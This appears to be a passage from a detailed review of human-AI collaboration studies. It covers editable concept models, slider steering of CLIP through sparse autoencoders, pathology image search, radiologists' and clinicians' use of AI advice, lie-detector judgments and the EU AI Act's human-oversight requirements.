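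Among participants who could change the features, 31 of 87 judging emails and 30 of 86 judging sparrows (about 35% of each group) never changed any. The instructions had asked them to correct the features even when they agreed with the label.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the sparrow results, accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83% to 86%. This was significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the label (*p* = 0.049), and is the main evidence that editable concepts are better than the label alone.

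The remaining participants rejected 65% of the wrong labels and accepted 91% of the right ones. Excluding non-users raised the first rate by five points and the second by only two, so the researchers attribute the improvement mainly to better resistance to the AI's mistakes. But there were four times as many right labels as wrong ones, so by these rounded figures the change on right labels added 1.6 points to overall accuracy and the change on wrong labels added 1.0. The advantage over people who saw only the label was also significant only where the AI was right (*p* = 0.031), so the clearest difference between the two groups was that people who edited wrongly rejected fewer right labels.

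People who click on boxes may also be more attentive or motivated than people who don't. The label-only group presumably included some people as disengaged as those who ignored the boxes, but that group had no boxes to click on, so nobody could identify and exclude them.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection but think it unlikely to explain the whole result. If motivated people simply do better, excluding the others should have helped just as much with the emails, but the researchers report no comparable improvement there.

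This reply is weaker than it looks, because the exclusion did help somewhat with the emails. Before the exclusion, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.15 times as high with editable concepts as with only the label, and afterwards they were about 1.41 times as high. For sparrows, the ratio rose from about 1.39 to 1.9. The improvement for emails was smaller, and the difference between the two conditions still wasn't significant after the exclusion, but self-selection would produce a change in this direction. People did no better on the particular emails where they edited something, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the editing.

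The sparrow data are better evidence against self-selection. People were right on 88% of the birds where they changed a feature, compared with 79% where they didn't. Among people who changed a feature at least once, the odds of a correct answer were still 2.89 times as high on the birds where they did so (95% interval 1.46 to 5.72), so the difference doesn't come merely from comparing keen participants with idle ones.

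However, users also chose which birds to intervene on. A user who notices that the model has missed a stripe has looked closely at the chest, and might have named the bird correctly without intervening.

The fairest test of editing compares everyone who could edit with everyone who saw the same concepts but couldn't, because the researchers assigned most participants to these groups at random. The groups scored 83% and 82%, which is no evidence of a benefit. If the option to edit had no effect on people who never used it, a one-point gap would mean a gain of about one and a half points for the 65% who did. The study could have missed a larger gain, but the 86% figure alone is not enough to establish one.

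Exclusions also complicate the sparrow results. The researchers dropped 196 people who had failed an attention check, including 130 who worked without support, 38 who saw only the label, and nine who could edit. The people left in the first two groups may therefore have been unusually careful, which would make the benefits of concepts look smaller than they are. The researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to specific conditions to refill the depleted groups. The results were much the same when they analyzed only the 400 people they had assigned at random.

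### Why editing might work for sparrows and not for emails

People corrected features more accurately for birds than for emails. For birds, they changed 33% of the features the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

Correct features were much more common than incorrect ones, so even a low rate of needless changes matters. If the model got one of the six features wrong, sparrow users would change an average of 0.33 wrong features and 0.25 right ones per photograph, and email users would change 0.22 wrong and 0.45 right ones. About two-thirds of the features that email users changed would already have been correct.

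Some of those changes may have been reasonable, though, because people can disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone". When two of the researchers independently judged the features of the test items, they agreed on 90% of the bird features but only 74% of the email features. The email dataset's annotations came from language models. If there is no clear fact about whether a feature is present, users' corrections to it can't reliably fix the label.

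People also clicked for reasons other than doubt, since the instructions encouraged them to explore how clicking would affect the label. Bogani and colleagues have released their data, which could help show what people did when a click changed a correct label.

### When a faulty reason discredits a right label

A concept bottleneck model can give the right label even when it misjudges some features. In the toy example, the model still misses the Savannah Sparrow's crest after the user corrects the stripe, but the total is high enough to give the right label. A user who notices this mistake may conclude that the model can't identify sparrows and reject the correct label.

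Bogani and colleagues looked for this in an exploratory analysis of the sparrow experiment. They counted the wrongly detected features in each photograph (at most two) and considered only birds that the AI had labelled correctly. With fixed concepts, each additional wrong feature multiplied the odds that a person accepted the correct label by 0.72. For example, if 90% of people accepted a label with no wrong features, about 87% would accept it with one and 82% with two.

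When users could edit the concepts, faults made almost no difference to whether they accepted a correct label. The odds of acceptance rose slightly with each fault, by a factor the paper gives as 1.12 in one place and 1.21 in another. The effect of faults differed significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.042), which suggests that letting people edit the concepts may prevent some wrong rejections.

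This evidence is tentative. The decline with fixed concepts wasn't significant on its own (*p* = 0.415), and its 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 1.59, so faults might have made people more willing to accept. The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger than the evidence for harm in either group. The researchers think the analysis was probably underpowered, and a *p*-value just below 0.05 in an exploratory analysis could easily be due to chance.

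Still, there is good reason to expect the effect, because a visible fault in detection is evidence that the label may be wrong. When the researchers gave *f* the true features of the 59 test photographs, it labelled all of them correctly. With the features that *g* detected, it was right 81.4% of the time. All of its wrong labels therefore came from the detection step, so it is reasonable for a user to become suspicious on seeing a bad detection.

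The trouble is that right labels come with plenty of bad detections too. The published precision and recall figures imply that the model misjudged about 137 of the 354 features in those photographs, or 39%. It mislabelled 11 birds, and even if it had got all six features wrong for each of them, that would account for only 66 errors. The other 71 would belong to the 48 correctly labelled birds, an average of about one and a half each. (These counts rely on CUB-200's annotations, which describe the species and not the individual photograph, so a user wouldn't see every error.)

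The display also makes faults look more important than they are. A box is blue whether the model detected a feature at +0.1 or +0.9, although the weaker detection contributes a ninth as much to the total. A user who sees "striped chest" in blue beside a plain-chested bird can't tell that the stripe barely affected the prediction. Someone shown only the predicted label would not see this error, so it could not make them doubt the prediction.

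Editing lets users check whether an error affected the label. They can switch off the stripe that the model wrongly detected and see if the label changes. If it doesn't, the error was harmless and they have less reason to reject the label. If it does, the new label is based on a more accurate list of features. Choosing patches brought no significant gain in accuracy. Editing features has an advantage over that method because users can often see a feature's correct setting in the photograph, while there is no single correct selection of patches.

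But people who edit still notice the model's faults. Among participants judging sparrows, those who had used the boxes agreed less strongly than label-only users that the AI could outperform a novice (median ratings of 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, *p* = 0.005), even though they accepted more of its correct labels. A low opinion of a model does not have to lead users to reject correct predictions if they can check each one.

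### Dermatologists and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found less benefit from corrections. The researchers asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten pictures each as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The AI diagnosed 70% of the pictures correctly, and everyone could adjust its 22 features with sliders. The researchers also had 104 lay people play blackjack with an AI that suggested moves, and half of the players could edit what it had detected about the cards.

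Here, too, many people never intervened. Seven of the 12 experts adjusted a feature, and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could.

The experts agreed with the AI's original diagnosis on 65.6% of the pictures where they intervened and 81.8% of those where they didn't. Furby and colleagues suggest that intervening helped people match their trust to the AI's accuracy of 70%, while the others trusted it too much. But rejecting more labels is only useful if the rejected labels are wrong. Experts who intervened gave correct diagnoses 78.6% of the time and the rest 78.0%, so there is little sign that they had become better at choosing which labels to reject. The agreement rates also come from just 32 pictures with an intervention and 88 without, and experts may have used the sliders when they already disagreed with the AI.

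The blackjack players, by contrast, agreed with the AI's suggestion more often after adjusting its features (83.3%) than before (76.7%). Their accuracy did not rise significantly, and Furby and colleagues warn that interventions can make lay people trust a model too much.

In most groups, people's changes made the features more accurate but not the model's answers. The researchers think the models relied on different features from the ones people considered important. Only 14 of the experts' 93 adjustments changed the diagnosis. By contrast, the sparrow model used six features and always gave the right label when all six were correct, so correcting the features would also correct the label.

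Bogani and colleagues point out other weaknesses in the earlier study. Each blackjack group had only 13 people, and players had to use a continuous slider for facts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card was worth ten. The dermatology experiment had no group without concepts, so it can't show whether seeing or editing them changed how often experts rejected a correct diagnosis.

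## What practitioners report when they can steer a vision model

Users could correct six features in Bogani and colleagues' sparrow model because the researchers had built the model around them. Most vision models have no predefined list of features. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, turns a photograph into hundreds of numbers, few of which correspond to a recognisable feature such as a striped chest. Some recent tools extract recognisable features from a trained model like CLIP and give users a slider for each one.

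Most of what researchers know about people using such tools comes from interviews and small user studies. Researchers can use these to learn how people use a tool, what they misunderstand and which problems they notice, but not to establish whether people get better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Where researchers did measure that ability, neither choosing patches nor correcting concepts clearly improved it.

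### How a slider changes CLIP's answer

CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, and training brings matching pictures and captions close together. To classify a photograph, the software writes a caption for each possible label, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", and picks the label whose caption is closest to the photograph.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild CLIP's internal numbers from a large stock of components, using only a few at a time. If *x* is CLIP's internal description of a photograph, then

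*x* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*.

Each *v* is the fixed direction of one component, and each *a* is how strongly that component is active in this photograph. The constant *b* is the same for every photograph, and *ε* is the part the autoencoder does not rebuild. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) used 30,000 components, of which at most 64 could be active for any one picture.

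To name a component, the software collects the pictures that activate it most and finds the word in a list that best matches them. It estimates each component's contribution to a label by multiplying the component's activation by the rate at which the label's score changes with that activation.

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, combined this with sliders in a web tool called SemanticLens. The user sees the label and a ranked list of components, moves one or more sliders, and runs the classification again. A slider has a setting *m* between −1 and +1:

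new activation = *a*(1 + *m*).

At a setting of −1 the component disappears, at 0 it is unchanged, and at +1 it doubles. An inactive component stays inactive at every setting because any multiple of zero is zero.

Suppose a photograph shows a banana with the word "zebra" written across it. In invented numbers, and leaving out all but two components, the scores might look like this:

| Component | Adds to "banana" | Adds to "zebra" |
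|---|---|---|
| Yellow fruit | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Written word | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.90 |

CLIP predicts "zebra". If the user removes the written word, the score for "zebra" drops to zero and the label changes to "banana". The user can instead keep the word and set the fruit slider to +0.5, which raises the score for "banana" to 1.20 and changes the label too.

### What eight practitioners did with the sliders

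Labarta and colleagues interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers for about 40 minutes each, while the participants worked on two debugging tasks and thought aloud. Only one participant had steered a model this way before. In one task, text in the picture had misled CLIP. In the other, CLIP tended to predict a lower-status profession when the picture showed a woman instead of a man, such as "nurse" for a doctor.

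Participants first had only the ranked components and sample pictures, and got the sliders once they had formed an idea of the cause or stopped making progress. Without the sliders, all eight looked for connections between components and predictions. With them, all eight ran at least one test by changing a component and checking the label. Six had stated a hypothesis beforehand, while the other two tried sliders until something worked.

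All eight corrected the predictions in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts for the misleading text and 1.5 for the gender bias. Seven mostly removed components they suspected. Labarta and colleagues think the tool may encourage this, because it ranks components by how much they contributed to the wrong answer.

The participants' reasons for trusting the explanations also changed. Before they had the sliders, two expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust mainly on how the model responded to their changes. One of them called the correction of a label "a proof for the hypothesis". But five participants acknowledged without prompting that their causal claims had limits, and one described the link between slider and output as only a correlation.

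Everyone got the sliders second, so practice with the interface could explain some of this shift, as the researchers point out. The sample is also small. Even if the eight had been drawn at random from all practitioners, six out of eight would be compatible with a true share from about 40% to over 90%.

Seven participants named at least one risk. Three worried that changing one component would affect others, and one of them wanted a score showing how much harm a local fix would do elsewhere. Three warned that a change that corrects one picture might not work on others. Two thought that steering too hard could damage the model's performance, and two thought that several changes at once would be hard to interpret.

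Separate tests of CLIP somewhat support the worry about damage. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found that steering with sparse components can make classification worse when the autoencoder reconstructs the images poorly. Its proposed method turns steering off in those cases.

The interviews provide little evidence about wrong rejections. Participants saw the true label next to each picture, so they never had to decide whether CLIP was right. They were correcting known mistakes, and a correction counted as successful when the output matched that label. The causes of the mistakes were also fairly easy to see, and one participant asked for a case that they couldn't have worked out by looking at the picture.

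### What interactivity added to three kinds of explanation

The bird study by Panigrahi and colleagues covers more ways of interacting. Its 24 participants all had academic or research affiliations and formed four groups of six, with high or low expertise in machine learning and in birds. Each person tried mock-ups of three kinds of explanation:

- a heatmap, which colours the parts of the photograph by importance
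- a concept explanation, which scores named features such as "wings" in a bar chart
- a prototype explanation, which points to important regions learned from training photographs.

Each kind came in a static version and three interactive ones. One had a slider that hid the less important parts, and another showed labels or locations when the user hovered over something. The third was the editable bird described earlier.

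Participants liked the first two additions because they didn't change the explanation itself. Twelve said the slider made explanations less overwhelming, and 18 liked the hover labels. Participants rated the hover version significantly easier to connect to the photograph than any other version, and preferred it to both the static version and the editable bird.

Most participants said in the interviews that the editable bird helped them understand the model's reasoning. On the questionnaire, however, their ratings of understanding did not differ significantly among the four versions. They did rate the editable version as having significantly more information than the others.

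Panigrahi and colleagues recommend limiting users to one edit at a time and a small range of options and outputs, and providing a static default view that makes sense even if the user never touches a control. But SemanticLens lets users move several sliders before running the model again, which worried two of Labarta and colleagues' participants.

Participants in the bird study had to name the most and least important parts of the bird according to the explanation. Someone could do this perfectly and still be unable to judge whether the model had identified the bird correctly.

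### Pathologists who refined an image search

An older study, *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019), looked at pathologists who had to decide whether a surprising result was the software's mistake or their own. They used SMILY, a search tool that takes a picture of tissue and returns similar pictures from earlier patients, along with those patients' diagnoses. SMILY doesn't offer a diagnosis of its own.

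It does this by turning each picture into a point in a space with 128 dimensions and finding the nearest points. Pathologists could refine the search in three ways:

- **By region:** They cropped the picture to the part that mattered, and SMILY searched with that crop.
- **By example:** They marked useful results, and SMILY searched from the average of those points, ignoring the original picture.
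- **By concept:** They moved a slider for a medical feature such as fused glands, and SMILY shifted the search point in the direction associated with that feature.

The tools mostly worked as intended. Pathologists who compared results without knowing which search had produced them found more of the desired feature in the refined results in 88% of cases for regions, 82% for examples and 99% for concepts.

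Twelve pathologists then assessed six prostate images each, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary search tool. They rated SMILY's results as more useful (4.7 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale), the tool as more capable (6.0 against 4.7), and the work as slightly less effortful. But the interface had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy (*p* = 0.55). With only 36 diagnoses per interface, the study could have missed a real effect in either direction. Cai and colleagues say detecting a subtle effect would require a full clinical trial.

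Sometimes SMILY returned pictures of a condition the pathologist hadn't considered. One participant kept seeing PIN, a type of abnormal prostate tissue, and remarked, "Now I'm questioning myself." To check whether the software was at fault, pathologists cropped out whatever they thought was skewing the results and searched again.

If the PIN pictures disappear once a certain gland is excluded, the gland probably caused them to appear. The gland could be irrelevant, or it could be a sign of PIN that the pathologist missed. Telling which requires medical knowledge, which these participants had. A novice who changed the selected patches and saw "Rufous Hummingbird" become "Anna Hummingbird" would have much less basis for judging the change.

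Some pathologists began cropping out areas that had caused trouble before, without waiting for a bad result. This could save time, but it could also remove evidence against their first opinion. One participant worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search. Cai and colleagues found no sign that decisions were worse with SMILY, but warned that people might search only for evidence that supports what they already believe.

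*Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) describes PathSearch, a later pathology search tool from a different group. Four pathologists diagnosed cases alone and then with the five most similar slides it retrieved, and their average accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.81. This is promising for image search, but the reader study did not test the kind of refinement that SMILY offered.

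### When the model's response is mistaken for understanding

People can change a model's output by changing its input without understanding the model. In Labarta and colleagues' interviews, one participant corrected the labels in the misleading-text task after four attempts without recognising the problem or finding the component responsible. Only one of the eight participants correctly understood what the slider did. Several thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another thought it retrained the model.

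A response also doesn't show whether the original label was right. In the toy example, setting the fruit slider to +0.5 changed "zebra" to "banana", which was correct. Suppose the photograph instead shows a real zebra with a banana in the foreground. The stripes add 0.90 to "zebra" and the fruit adds 0.80 to "banana", so CLIP correctly answers "zebra". Setting the fruit slider to +0.5 raises "banana" to 1.20 and again changes the label. The user has learned that the label is sensitive to the fruit component, but would be wrong to reject "zebra".

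One participant in the interviews used this method, turning up a banana component until CLIP predicted "Banana". The prediction was correct, but the participant knew that because the screen showed the true label.

With a strong enough push, some components can produce their own label on almost any picture. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, forced single components to very high activations and averaged the effect over many images. A "Dragon" component moved most of the probability to "dragon". That is strong evidence about what the component does, and no evidence that any of the photographs contained a dragon. (SemanticLens can only double a component, so its effects are usually milder.)

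A user who turns down one component and sees no change can't conclude that the corresponding part of the picture is irrelevant. Joseph and colleagues examined 12,000 components in one layer and found that only 1,322, or 11%, met their threshold for being steerable. Some of the others may not affect the answer, but some may work only in combination or represent something missing from the list of labels.

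Researchers also disagree about what changing a model's internal activity reveals. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that changing this activity along a chosen direction can alter the output through a normally dormant pathway, so that the model responds to a feature it doesn't ordinarily use. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that the first paper's definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would include a direction that plainly carries the signal in a toy network.

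People's own sense of how well they understand a model is unreliable. *Features of Explainability* (2022) notes that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex causal mechanisms, so it also tested whether they could predict what a system would do. A similar test for SemanticLens would give users pictures they hadn't seen and ask them to predict the new label before moving a slider.

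*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared what-if explanations that gave a single changed input that would alter the answer with ones that gave a range. Only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding compared with a control group. A slider could let users find a range themselves. But Labarta and colleagues' participants usually needed only one or two attempts to get the label they wanted, so they had little reason to explore further.

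A false sense of understanding could lead people to accept too many of an AI's predictions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged loan applications. Participants decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could explore it through a dashboard or a chat, which included a tool for editing the applicant's details and seeing the new prediction. Both groups relied on the AI too much. The researchers suspect the cause was an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do.

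Steering could also lead people to reject correct predictions. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran randomised experiments with 1,296 people per task. In two of the three tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of pretrial release. Some could change details such as the defendant's age and see how the AI's prediction changed.

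In those two tasks, people with the interactive version were more likely to find the AI's help useful, but they were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more likely to focus on age and race, and less likely to identify the model's most important features. They made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Because there were only two possible answers, each of those mistakes meant they had rejected a correct prediction. Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations may reinforce people's existing biases.

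## Wrong rejections by clinicians and other judges of AI advice

People also reject correct AI advice when they can't steer the AI. A doctor who reads an X-ray with AI assistance usually sees a fixed prediction and can follow it or not. If doctors wrongly reject such predictions, label changes can't be the cause, and the actual cause may also have affected the people judging birds.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

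In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; first version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave the probability that each of several problems was present. The main analysis covers two of these problems, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart.

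Radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. One group read every patient's X-ray under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another group read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. The largest group read different patients' X-rays in each condition.

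For each problem, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Many of these problems have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a problem as present if the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists averaged above 50%.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

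Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The first is automation neglect, which means giving the AI's evidence too little weight compared with one's own. They fitted a formula to the estimates that radiologists gave with and without the AI:

log odds with the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading).

The odds of something with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). The evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which the AI's output should multiply those odds. Someone who weighed everything correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88.

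People can take correct advice into account and still reject it. Suppose a radiologist gives a cloudy area a probability of 30%, and the AI's output should multiply the odds by nine. With full weight on both, the probability rises to 79%. With the estimated weights, it rises to only 46%. A radiologist who acts only on probabilities above 50% would still dismiss the finding, even after raising their estimate by 16 percentage points because of the AI.

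The second error is that radiologists treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it had read the same X-ray. Suppose a problem affects 10% of patients, the radiologist's estimate is 50%, and the AI's is 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise their estimate, to about 59% with the estimated weights. A radiologist who remembered that the AI had read the same X-ray would probably lower it. In the data, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although the correct adjustment was downward.

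This second error explains why the AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate. In the researchers' model, people who only underweight the AI's predictions still benefit from them, but less than they could. In the experiment, radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a problem was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Open distrust doesn't seem to be the cause. The radiologists had studied 50 examples of the AI's output before they began, and in a survey at the end only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

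The study shows that radiologists underused the AI's evidence. It doesn't directly measure how often they rejected a correct finding, because the AI gave probabilities rather than labels they had to accept or reject.

### Who benefits, and whether the formula is right

Individual results varied widely around these averages, and about 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a 2024 re-analysis by Yu and colleagues found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who will benefit. Later work by Martin found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

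*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) also challenges the formula itself. In its experiment, 377 people saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. They then saw an AI recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues' formula implies that people who are nearly certain will revise their beliefs least. In this experiment, those people revised their beliefs most when the AI contradicted them. Two other rules predicted the revisions better. Under one, people who already agree with the recommendation don't change their beliefs, and people who disagree move part of the way to the nearest belief consistent with it.

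This rule leads to wrong rejections too. On average, people didn't raise their estimate after "More likely Over 21" if it was already above about 62%. Suppose people who start lower go halfway to 62%. Someone who starts at 45% ends at 53.5% and changes their mind. Someone who starts at 20% moves much further, to 41%, but still thinks the person is under 21.

The participants were lay people looking at faces, and they saw a recommendation instead of a probability. The results therefore cast more doubt on the formula than on the finding that radiologists underused the AI. In both experiments, people typically moved towards the AI's advice, but only part of the way. Half of Kovach and colleagues' participants also received details about the AI's accuracy, and the same patterns appeared in both halves.

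### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

Other radiologists have relied on AI too much. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that appeared to be an AI's suggestion, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the rate of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

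Even when the AI's suggestion was correct, inexperienced readers gave a different, and therefore wrong, rating about 20% of the time, and very experienced readers did so about 18% of the time. Over the whole set, a very experienced reader would make about five errors on the 28 mammograms with a correct suggestion and six or seven on the 12 with an incorrect one.

These results are compatible with the underweighting that Agarwal and colleagues found. Someone who moves part of the way towards every suggestion will sometimes accept a wrong one when they are unsure and reject a correct one when they are confident but mistaken.

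People also defer to bad advice from humans. The same 2026 paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not it had the AI label.

### What clinicians did with mostly correct predictions

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied both good and bad AI advice. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to assess hospital patients who were severely short of breath. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. An AI scored each condition from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant the condition was likely.

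The AI made 135 predictions for 45 patients. The researchers sorted these into 107 that the AI got mostly right (91% accuracy) and 28 that it got mostly wrong (10% accuracy).

On the mostly right predictions, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 80% of the time without the AI and 86% of the time with it. They would have reached 91% by copying the AI's answers. If they corrected none of the AI's mistakes, they must have rejected about 5 of every 91 correct predictions. If they corrected all of its mistakes, they must have rejected about 14 of every 91. They therefore wrongly rejected about 5% to 15% of the AI's correct diagnoses. This estimate is rough because the published accuracies have wide margins of error.

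The clinicians' accuracy on treatment decisions was further from the AI's. They chose correctly 76% of the time without the AI and 81% when they saw all its predictions.

### When the software withholds a prediction

The study's main purpose was to test selective prediction, in which the software hides predictions that are likely to mislead and leaves those decisions to the clinician. Designers often assume that clinicians will then decide as they would without AI.

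Each clinician assessed three patients without the AI and then six with it. Three of those six had at least one prediction from the mostly wrong set. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28 predictions in the mostly wrong set. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, which real software couldn't do, and they included a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect filter.

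These are the results for the conditions with bad predictions:

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed in diagnosis | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the bad predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatments. But clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the bad predictions, and significantly more than they had without the AI. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, though the paper doesn't mark that rise as significant. Overall diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome the researchers had named in advance, recovered almost completely.

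The additional missed treatments occurred because clinicians weren't shown the AI's score, so they are not wrong rejections. A clinician who sees "the model defers to you" has no prediction to accept or reject.

One explanation that Jabbour and colleagues consider is that clinicians took the message to mean that the condition was absent. The errors fit this explanation. When a patient had the condition, the hidden prediction was usually a mistaken "unlikely", and clinicians missed treatments about as often when it was hidden as when it was shown. Everyone in this group had confirmed beforehand that deferral didn't mean the AI thought the condition was absent, but they may have forgotten this or not fully absorbed it. Another possible explanation is that the scores for the other conditions drew clinicians' attention away from the one without a score.

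The three patients judged without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could account for part of the difference between judgments with and without AI. An exploratory analysis found that missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

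### Confident accusations of lying

People can also reject an AI's advice to avoid harming someone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether short accounts of personal experiences, such as a car accident or an operation, were truthful. Half were lies. Each account came with a score from a supposed lie detector, from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants rated it on the same scale.

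The detector was fictitious, which let the researchers set its accuracy at 89% for one group and 54% for the other. They analysed the answers of 373 people after excluding 120 others, mostly for failing attention checks.

Participants' scores differed more from the detector's as its confidence rose, especially when it classified an account as a lie. The table gives the average difference between the participant's score and the detector's for the accurate version. Positive numbers mean participants scored the account as more truthful than the detector did.

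| Detector's confidence | After "lie" | After "truth" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | +7.9 | +8.2 | +8.0 |
| Poorly confident | +11.6 | +4.6 | +8.1 |
| Moderately confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +5.6 |
| Confident | +25.2 | −8.5 | +8.4 |
| Very confident | +26.4 | −15.1 | +5.7 |

The larger departure doesn't have to mean a rejection, though Loconte and colleagues read it as an aversion to confident judgments. Someone who always halves the detector's score would turn −46 into −23 and −6 into −3, departing further from the confident accusation while agreeing with both. Participants were more persuaded by confident accusations. Very confident accusations averaged about −45, so participants' own scores averaged about −19, still on the side of a lie, compared with about +3 after indecisive accusations.

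The last column averages the two differences to separate this general caution from a reluctance to accuse. If people shrink the detector's scores equally in both directions and then add a fixed lean towards truth, the average cancels the shrinking and leaves the lean. This average is between about 5 and 9 points at every level of confidence, for the inaccurate detector as well. People did lean towards believing others, but there is little sign that they leaned further when the detector made an accusation with high confidence.

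People still lost much of the accurate detector's value when they made the final judgment. The detector's AUC was 0.90, meaning it would score a randomly chosen true account above a randomly chosen lie 90% of the time. The AUC of people's final judgments was only 0.76. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which would not have changed if people had just shrunk every score by the same proportion and shifted them all by a fixed amount. They must therefore also have ranked many accounts wrongly. People who thought they were better than the detector tended to depart further from it.

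Loconte and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier study, in which Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) let people overrule or adjust the judgments of a lie detector that was right 69% of the time. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

### When it is reasonable to reject a probable accusation

A person who must decide whether to accuse someone should consider the cost of each mistake. If a false accusation costs *F* and a missed lie costs *M*, accusing is the better choice only when

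probability of a lie > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed lie, accepting an accusation is justified only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, so one that is 89% likely to be right qualifies. If a false accusation is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and rejecting the same accusation is reasonable even though most such rejections will be wrong.

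Loconte and colleagues suggest that the social cost of a false accusation made participants cautious, which could explain the lean towards truth. But this cost is a reason not to act on a belief, and participants were reporting how truthful an account seemed. They had no stake in the outcome and no information about what would happen to the person accused. The cost also wouldn't justify resisting an accusation more because the detector was more confident, as long as confidence indicates accuracy. (In this experiment it didn't, because the researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, but participants had no way of knowing that.)

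The same reasoning applies to medicine, often in the opposite direction. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating severe breathlessness may do more harm than overtreating it. A doctor who treats a patient for pneumonia even though the AI correctly rated it unlikely has wrongly rejected the prediction, but may have had good reason to treat.

### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people responsible must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the law describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" it, and stop the system. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces a further requirement,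 that they understand the system's capacities and limitations.

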